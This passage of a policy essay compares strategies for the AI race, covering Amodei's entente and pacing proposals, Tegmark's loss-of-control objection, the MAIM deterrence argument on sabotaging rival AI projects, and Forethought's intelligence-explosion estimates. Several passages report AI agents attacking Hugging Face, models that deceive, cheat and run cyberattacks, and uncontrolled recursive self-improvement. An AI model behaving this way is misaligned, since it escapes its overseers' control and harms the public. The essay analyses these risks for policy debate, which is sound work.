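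If the project succeeded, a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history, and because of the need for secrecy, few people would be watching. The Harrises borrow some safeguards from the rules for launching nuclear weapons, such as codes, independent approvals and checks for signs that an official is acting under pressure. But a nuclear commander chooses from a short list of actions, while a person using a superintelligence can ask it for almost anything, and the Harrises leave open how anyone would check those requests.

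## Amodei's coalition of democracies and his later call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Aschenbrenner expect AI to advance at about the same speed, but Amodei would leave companies to build it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wanted the democracies to get ahead of their rivals quickly. By September 2026 he was asking the democracies to slow down while still keeping China behind them.

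### The entente strategy

Most of the 2024 essay is about what AI could do for human welfare. Losey (2024), in *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, sums up its medical forecast as 100 years of progress in a decade, the same tenfold pace that Aschenbrenner expects for weapons. In a shorter passage on geopolitics, Amodei proposes an "entente strategy":

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them.
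2. The coalition uses its lead, which may be only temporary, to gain military superiority.
3. It offers a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support.
4. Its adversaries, by now isolated, find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing.

The medical forecast matters to the strategy because the coalition would offer cures and economic growth. Speed matters most at the last step. A government is unlikely to give up its own AI programme for medicines it could develop itself two years later, but it would lose far more by refusing if the coalition were decades ahead. At ordinary speed, chip restrictions would still hamper a rival, but the bargain would be much less tempting.

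In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei filled in many of the details. Members would trade chips freely, follow compatible safety rules, defend each other against hostile AI, and coordinate drug approvals so that new medicines reach patients sooner. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs, and less democratic countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards. In Aschenbrenner's version, the wider circle of countries gets benefits for agreeing not to build superintelligence. Each new member of Amodei's coalition makes it more attractive to join, but also gives smugglers another country to buy chips from.

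Amodei also writes that a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Those armies were more than 400 years apart, so taken literally the comparison implies well over a century of military progress for every year of lead. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of progress. Amodei probably meant a vivid image rather than an estimate, but the difference between the two figures matters because nuclear weapons might still deter an army that is 30 years ahead.

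### Why the companies would stay private

In international relations, securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to national survival so that exceptional measures seem justified. Amodei's strategy fits this description because he compares AI to nuclear weapons and expects it to become the dominant source of military and economic power. But the exceptional measures he proposes would mainly restrict foreign buyers of chips. American companies would still choose their own research, raise their own money and own the results.

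His reason, given in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is his worry that AI cannot safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". Like Aschenbrenner, he fears armies of machines that never refuse an order, so he suggests giving a legal review panel or the courts an off switch. For the companies, he wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test large models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block any model that failed.

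In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei had already set limits on what democracies may do with AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own population. These limits partly answer Current Affairs' accusation that he divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, but they don't explain what the coalition should do if its most powerful member ignores them.

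It may also be hard to keep an industry private after describing it this way. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports an argument by Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once AI is supposed to settle national security. Amodei grants that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponizable nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures. If that happens, Aschenbrenner's argument about who should command a superintelligence will apply to Anthropic too.

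### DeepSeek and the length of the lead

In January 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that American chip restrictions had not failed, although DeepSeek's success seemed to show that they had. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He judged DeepSeek's V3 model to be about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been in line with the trend.

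Amodei argued that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips, worth about $1 billion. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $100 billion worth.

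Amodei therefore reasoned that if China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have powerful AI, and China might pull ahead by devoting more talent to military uses and drawing on its large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, the United States and its allies would be the only ones with powerful AI, at least for a while. Amodei was unsure how long that would last, but he thought AI systems might help build smarter ones, so that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

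The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on the feedback loop. If the loop does not sustain itself, export controls only delay China until its own chip industry catches up. A delay of several years could still be worth having. But Amodei's worry about China's industrial base implies that factories matter a great deal, which weakens the idea that the best models decide the contest.

Amodei's expected date for powerful AI has also moved a little. In June 2026 he thought it was likely if existing trends continued for another year or two, which means 2027 or 2028. Each year of waiting gives China more time to make its own chips.

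404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described Amodei as offering a choice between all-powerful AI owned by Americans and all-powerful AI owned by the Chinese. Both options assume that the owners can control the AI, and Amodei does not discuss the possibility that they can't in the DeepSeek essay.

### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark had focused on the risk of losing control of AI in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (October 2024, also titled *The Hopium Wars*), his reply to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. He argued that if nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, the country that builds it first gains nothing it can use, and a lead in chips only means that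 it could lose control sooner.

Tegmark can accept Amodei's forecast of rapid AI progress. The forecast strengthens Tegmark's objection, because the faster AI improves, the less time researchers have to learn how to control it. The two disagree about whether researchers can achieve that control before the race ends. Tegmark's essay is also an early version of the broader argument that racing defeats its own purpose.

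Amodei's first substantial answer came in *The Adolescence of Technology*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he considered disaster plausible but not inevitable, and he wanted democracies to move fast enough to stay ahead of autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. As precautions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wanted developers to train each model on a "constitution" (a written set of values and principles), monitor models constantly, and publish the problems they found. He also wanted the law to require developers to be open about their practices.

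These measures could make control more likely, but it may be impossible to control a system much smarter than its developers. If monitoring reveals a problem, someone must still be willing to stop, and a company in a close race has a strong reason to continue.

By September 2026 Amodei had a better answer, which was to use some of the lead to work on safety. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting the democracies' lead to be as large as possible, to provide "breathing room". A country that is far ahead can wait while its researchers work on safety, so on this view chip controls help with the problem Tegmark raised. But this works only if the leading country does wait, and in 2024 Amodei's plan was to develop AI quickly.

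### The letter and the call to slow down

The laboratory employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that month, but the attack was not yet a major public issue in mid-August. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified ability level are developed, and notes that the letter called for international pacing.

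According to the AI blogger Zvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most signatories wanted to avoid an intelligence explosion, not to stop AI or even make it slow by historical standards. They mostly wanted it to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents wanted. He quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to it. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible has little reason to sign.

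Amodei (2026) published his own call to slow down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September and gave two reasons for it. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also took the Hugging Face attack as a warning. He feared that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

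He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. He says that studying the dangers of AI agents on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behavior directly. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent it on making AI behave as intended. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, adds that he wants time for testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

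He proposes three measures:

- **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts get access like that of employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and the White House Accord later encouraged other companies to follow.
- **Coordination among democracies:** their AI companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Government would have to help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.
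- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly supported the call to slow down, but they may not have meant the same thing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk also said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse but would not address Amodei's main concern, which is AI that helps to build better AI inside the company.

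A limit on progress also needs a way to measure progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A company could check perplexity during training, but it might not reflect gains from later training or from many agents working together, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

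### What changed between the two essays

| | *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) | *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A forecast of roughly tenfold progress once powerful AI exists | An acceleration already under way |
| Evidence | Trends, and a judgement of what more intelligence could achieve | Faster progress inside the companies, and the Hugging Face attack |
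| Desired pace | Develop AI quickly | Gain a year or two for safety work |
| Purpose of the lead | Military superiority and bargaining power | Also breathing room |
| China | An adversary to outcompete until it accepts the bargain | An adversary to keep behind, and a possible party to an agreement |
| Government | Restricts chips and builds the alliance | Also requires evaluators, helps companies coordinate and negotiates with China |

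The new evidence that AI is dangerous is stronger than the new evidence that it is speeding up its own development. The attack on Hugging Face happened, and anyone can read the investigations. How much AI has accelerated its own development is still in dispute, and much of the data belongs to Anthropic. If the acceleration turned out to be mild, Amodei's case for evaluators and safety standards would still hold, but the case for slowing everyone down would be much weaker, because safety research might then keep up without a slowdown.

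Amodei has given government a larger role at each stage. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and in June 2026 Amodei wanted officials to be able to block a dangerous model. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation that included speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He would still leave the laboratories in private hands. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation cannot keep up with AI and would replace the regulator with a government project, whereas Amodei now wants to slow AI until regulation can keep up. But Amodei also complains that Congress can take several years to act. Until it does, his plan relies on companies to set standards voluntarily, which Aschenbrenner thinks competition will prevent.

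His view of China has changed least. In the September essay he still asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also asked it to act against smuggling, remote access to foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. In November he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

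This limits how much time he can buy. A rough calculation is:

remaining lead = present lead − delay at home + delay in China

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. With a lead of that size, slowing American companies by a year would leave them two to five months behind, unless something also slowed China. The estimate is old, and the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers China too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. AI Futures Project argues that slower progress in America would also slow China, because the American models its companies draw on would be less capable. If neither argument holds, American companies could slow by a year and keep their lead only if chip controls or an agreement also slowed China.

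The controls make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony, and the policy commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei sought China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, as Stan reported. Chinese officials could also point to *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which Amodei wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". On the American side, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) gives the context.

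Amodei replies that the two policies are compatible, and in November he praised a new hotline on which the United States and China will report AI incidents. The hotline shows that rivals can cooperate while export controls remain in force, but it requires much less of China than slowing down would.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which abilities the lead consists of, how a slightly better model leads to military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Tegmark also asks the last question, and pacing is at least a partial answer to it. Amodei has no comparable answer to the question about military domination and relies mostly on images there, such as the Marines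 and the swordsmen.

### The charge of commercial interest

Some critics think Amodei's warnings serve his company. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get regulations that would hurt open models, and that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, has similarly accused it of fearmongering. The September essay came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf points out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He adds in his newsletter that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale (*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026).

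Several of the proposals would benefit Anthropic. A speed limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to keep developers in their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Chip controls and penalties for distillation would weaken the Chinese developers whose open models compete with Anthropic's. Amodei promises that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage.

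Ojha defends Amodei in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* as a man close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Alberto takes the essay at face value because he can find its weaknesses without questioning Amodei's motives. Amodei himself says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that at other times it doesn't.

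Zvi worries less about Anthropic's sincerity than about its strategy, which could do harm even if the company is perfectly sincere. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He admits that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to improve standards, and he considers even its own standards badly inadequate.

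Amodei's motives matter most where outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, as they largely do on how much AI has sped up its research. Embedded evaluators could check such claims. Karpf doubts they would change much, because voluntary monitors lack the serious government penalties that back Amodei's model, bank supervisors. The legislation Amodei proposed in November could supply those penalties, and it would bind Anthropic whatever his motives are.

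## Superintelligence Strategy and deterrence in place of a state project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that AI will soon speed up its own development, and that the result could decide which country dominates the others. But they oppose an American Manhattan Project for AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it could succeed, and that the fear of sabotage could keep every country from trying. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

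### How fast they expect AI to improve itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems do entirely on their own, unlike today's AI-assisted research. They imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research overall only ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year.

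Aschenbrenner reaches the same tenfold figure, but with about a hundred times as many researchers working at that speed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer their numbers as an illustration, so the doubts raised by scarce compute and diminishing returns apply to those numbers too.

Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument, the deterrence proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* also requires that progress not be too fast. If superintelligence followed within days of the first fully automated research, no rival could respond. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, says that most projections put the interval at months to years.

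### The deterrence argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even neutralize its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals' survival is at risk in both cases.
2. Rivals can detect and disrupt large AI projects.
3. They will therefore disrupt a project that seems close to success, beginning with covert interference and, if that fails, going as far as an open attack on the facilities.
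4. Each state expects this and refrains from a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, states threaten to stop an AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But unlike China or the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

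For the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises describe similar weaknesses and want to fix them, while *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping AI projects vulnerable to rival states.

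The first step depends heavily on the speed premise. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that no country may ever get far ahead if progress stays gradual. At that pace, China would have little reason to risk a war over a six-month gap. A defender of MAIM replied below their article that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability once progress accelerates.

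### Why an announced state project invites attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have in mind plans like the Commission's proposed "Manhattan Project". They picture a desert compound, visible by satellite, full of AI chips and leading researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Its stated purpose would be to give the United States a monopoly on superintelligence. They think China would be unlikely to wait for the project to succeed or lose control of its system.

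The announcement matters because a data centre can serve different purposes. A company's new data centre might run chatbots, so a foreign government could make a terrible mistake by attacking it on suspicion. A state that declares it is racing to superintelligence removes much of that doubt. *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper that the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* discusses alongside MAIM, also warns of great-power war.

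Keeping a project secret would avoid provoking rivals with an announcement, but a rival that discovered it would have good reason to assume the worst. Leaving the work to companies would not make it safe either, since a private laboratory on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China almost as much as a government one. The argument therefore rules out any bid for dominance, including a company's, but not a government project with a more limited purpose, such as testing models or protecting them from terrorists.

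Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to watch rival projects, prepare to disrupt them, and agree on rules that make disruption less likely to lead to war. They recommend telling rivals in advance how a response would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting other states see what the data centres do. AI development would stay with private companies rather than move to a state laboratory.

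Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States could reject this arrangement and instead protect its data centres, conceal its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules, and it would keep a decisive American victory possible. Aschenbrenner's project would need much the same protection.

### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

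Deterrence applies to states that have something to lose. Terrorists may not care about retaliation, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI from them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, companies would guard their model weights, and developers would add safeguards against requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

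The third part, competitiveness, is about keeping the United States strong while deterrence holds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the country to make more chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply, and to secure its supply chain for drones. They also want it to attract skilled immigrants and write legal rules for AI agents.

These two parts would make sense even if AI took decades to reach superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, who doubt that MAIM would work, support both. However, nonproliferation and deterrence require different levels of security. A laboratory has to keep out criminals and terrorists while remaining open enough for a major power to spy on it and, if necessary, disrupt its work. That may be possible while great powers have much better spies and hackers than anyone else, but it becomes difficult if AI gives smaller groups similar abilities.

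### Two months or two years to respond

Fast progress gives a rival its reason to intervene but also shortens its window for doing so, which runs from the start of a recursion until the system is too powerful for the rival to stop. Suppose the rival's intelligence services need six weeks to notice the recursion and four more to confirm it. Its government then takes four weeks to decide and issue a warning, and two weeks to act. The whole response takes 16 weeks.

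| | Two-month window | Two-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 9 weeks | 104 weeks |
| Rival confirms the recursion (week 10) | 1 week too late | 94 weeks left |
| Rival acts (week 16) | 7 weeks too late | 88 weeks left |

A rival with two years could demand an inspection, negotiate and try again if its first intervention failed, but a rival with two months would still be checking its intelligence reports when time ran out. Both cases fall within Hendrycks and Khoja's range of months to years, so the lower end of their estimate may be too short for their remedy to work.

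Even a 17-month window may leave little margin by this test. In the projection by Chan and colleagues, nine doublings of software quality take roughly that long, but each takes only 76 percent as long as the one before. The first four therefore take more than 12 months and the last five take less than five months. A government that became alarmed only after the fourth doubling, and then needed 16 weeks to respond, would act only about a month before the ninth.

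The rival could respond faster by preparing plans and authorizing officers to act on early signs. A six-week response would fit into the two-month window, but it would leave little time to discover that an alarm was false. The rival could also strike on suspicion alone, before a recursion began. A short window could therefore make war more likely. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how this could escalate, with each side wanting to strike first because it expects the other to strike early.

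If AI improved slowly enough, governments would have plenty of time to respond but little reason to. MAIM therefore works best when AI progress is fast enough to threaten a rival's survival but slow enough for governments to notice and react. Such a range of speeds may exist, but nobody knows whether AI progress will fall within it.

### Unclear red lines

A threat can influence a rival only if the rival has some idea of what would trigger it. Hendrycks suggests a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as one red line. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that a country could approach this line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. For example, by Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that AI completes with little supervision rose steeply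 in 2026, but there is no obvious point on the way to 100 percent at which a foreign government should intervene.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out. But everyone can see when a power grid fails, while automated research happens inside a company, where a foreign government might miss it or mistake ordinary programming for it.

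Inspections could help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but on their account it gets inspections only by making a credible threat. A state could avoid the circularity by threatening something other than dangerous AI projects, but he thinks other states would resist this as blackmail.

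Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, and stopping a project at that stage would leave far more time before superintelligence. But the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept earlier red lines only as a fallback, which they say may be necessary if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence.

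### Hidden projects and partial sabotage

Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centres reveals how close a country is to superintelligence. A new algorithm could matter as much. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised senior American officials even though they had been watching China's AI industry for years. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was preparing a recursion.

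Future projects might be even harder to find if developers learn to train models across many sites. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that poor visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. But he or she thought this would become a serious problem only later, because there are currently few frontier data centres and their security is terrible. States could agree to keep computing power concentrated, or threaten to disrupt any attempt to build a large underground site. Such threats might prevent some hidden projects, but they would give states another reason to attack.

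Even a rival that finds a project may only delay it. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, covert sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects without stopping either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise favours deterrence, also treats a permanent halt as implausible. It adds that the situation would be dangerously unstable if projects became so well protected against hacking and other sabotage that rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks.

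Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only needs to delay superintelligence for some years, until states have better means of verification. But repeated sabotage stops a project from advancing only if each disruption sets it back by at least as much time as the rival needs to prepare the next one. If the rival needs 16 weeks and each disruption sets the project back 12, the project still gains four weeks every round.

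In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the prospect of such losses would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja report the objection, a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would apply to especially risky methods, above all a recursion. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry, while one that persisted would have to spend heavily on protection and face harsher measures. This answer works only if a rival can tell a recursion from ordinary AI research, so it depends on solving the problems of red lines and visibility.

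### The danger of escalation

Sabotage could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore accept the risk of American superintelligence rather than risk a war to stop it. If American leaders expected China to hold back, its threat of sabotage would not deter them.

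Rehman and colleagues also call the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercive act is the pursuit of total dominance, and that sabotage is a defence against it. They argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They say poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs could lead to attacks even without MAIM, and that a known series of escalating responses would at least give the other side a chance to back down.

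This is a good answer if governments will consider attacking each other's data centres anyway. But in 2025 both governments still treated training AI as legitimate and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change, and want them to. If the norms changed before either country was near superintelligence, the main effect could be to make attacks on ordinary AI projects seem acceptable.

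Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose greater resilience, so that countries feel less pressure to win an all-out race. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between rivals instead of threats of preventive war. Both approaches address the first step of the MAIM argument, since a country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack.

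### Wang's warning of November 2026

Wang joined Meta as its first chief AI officer in June 2025. On 22 November 2026, in a post on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving", he wrote that humanity's actions over the next year would greatly affect its future. Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI system, Claude. Independent mathematicians consider the proof almost certainly valid, according to a Scientific American report cited in the Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*.

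Wang reasons that AI research is far less demanding than the Riemann Hypothesis, so AI will probably automate it. In a passage quoted by Raj (2026) in *Superintelligence is arriving*, he says AI still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". The lack of experimentation is important for the speed premise, because if experiments hold AI back, more intelligence may shorten the path to superintelligence less than the proof suggests. That would give rivals and regulators more time.

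Wang's view of the danger has changed less than his proposed response to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* already treated an uncontrolled recursion as a danger to everyone, but gave equal weight to the possibility that one state would control the result and dominate the rest. In 2026 Wang found it "hard to imagine" that people could control a fully unconstrained recursion. This view is close to Tegmark's objection to the entente strategy, and it gives Washington and Beijing less reason to race and more reason to agree on limits.

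In 2025 Wang expected governments to restrain each other through the threat of sabotage. In 2026 he appealed to the AI industry, in which he himself held a leading position, to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. The following day he added that this path was "not inevitable", and praised Meta for delaying its Muse model and for leading on the "SI Accords", which he said all its peers had signed (text in ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). The two positions are compatible, since companies could hold back while governments deterred one another.

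The statistician Will Fithian criticized him for not saying that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene. Common Dreams reports that Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international agreement with China. An appeal to the industry lacks the means of enforcement that MAIM at least had, dangerous as it was.

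Wang did mention one concrete measure. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all laboratories to use the vast majority of their computing power for serving people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. Outside inspectors might be able to check this split, which would make it more useful than a general promise of caution. But the remaining computing power could be very large. On Chan and colleagues' figures, even a tenth of OpenAI's computing power could run about two million automated researchers.

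## Forethought and RAND on one project or several

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American superintelligence project because rivals would attack it. Forethought objects that even if rivals left the project alone, whoever ran it might have more power than the rest of the country could check. Like Aschenbrenner, Forethought expects very fast progress. Researchers at RAND are less certain, and ask what a government should do when it can't tell whether AGI is two years away or twenty.

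### Where the century in a decade comes from

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, starts from the supply of thinking. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year, and get the figure by multiplying two trends:

- **Cheaper thinking.** In late 2022 a million tokens from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By early 2025 a better model produced as many for about $0.04. They put the fall at roughly tenfold a year.
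- **More chips.** The computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year.

This growth matters only once AI can do research, since a million copies of GPT-3.5 would not discover much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined effort of human researchers within two decades, and possibly within one. After that it would pull ahead quickly. If AI contributes 1 percent as much as people do and grows 25-fold a year, it contributes a quarter as much a year later and six times as much the year after. At fivefold growth, the rate in the paper's conservative scenario, it overtakes people in the third year. A mistake about what AI can do might therefore move the date when AI overtakes people by decades, compared with about a year for a large mistake about the growth rate.

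In the paper's model, a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold, and a rough calculation shows why. Growth of 4 percent a year multiplies human research effort by 50 over a century, which keeps discoveries coming as they get harder. Making the same discoveries in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as much effort again, for a total increase of about 500-fold. If research effort grew fivefold each year, it would increase that much in less than five years.

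The paper gives inconsistent figures for its conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in one passage and ten-billion-fold in another. Even the smaller figure leaves a wide margin. A shortage of good experiments is a bigger problem for the estimate, as it is for automated AI research.

### Why preparation can't wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the objection that making AI safe is the only problem worth working on now. The reasoning is that if superintelligence does what people want, it can solve the other problems, and if it doesn't, those problems hardly matter.

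They answer that some problems arrive before superintelligence. A small group might use less capable AI to seize a government, and would then control whatever came later. Some remedies also take years, no matter how clever the advisers are, because people have to negotiate treaties, wait for elections and learn enough to judge the advice.

Other opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. The paper suggests that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of having everything. They could therefore agree now that the winner will share, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. The paper acknowledges that the promise is hard to make credible, because the winner will have the least reason to keep it.

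These arguments lead to a long list of preparations for many institutions. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models and pay technical experts more. Democracies could spread data centres and chip production among themselves. Officials could agree in advance on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. According to Anthropic, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with little supervision in August 2026. The two measures differ slightly, but the figure suggests that such a sign might be only months or a few years away.

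One of their suggestions is to start the intelligence explosion sooner. If researchers use up the easy software improvements early, automated researchers will have fewer left to find all at once, and the peak speed of progress may be lower. Starting sooner would also leave less time for every other preparation on the list, so it makes sense only for someone who cares more about the peak speed than the starting date.

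Most of the measures on the list would cost little if an intelligence explosion never came, and MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to buying insurance. A single state project would be much more expensive. They mention it as an example of how solving one problem can worsen another, because merging the developers might stop them from neglecting safety to get ahead but could also concentrate power.

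### What merging the developers would change

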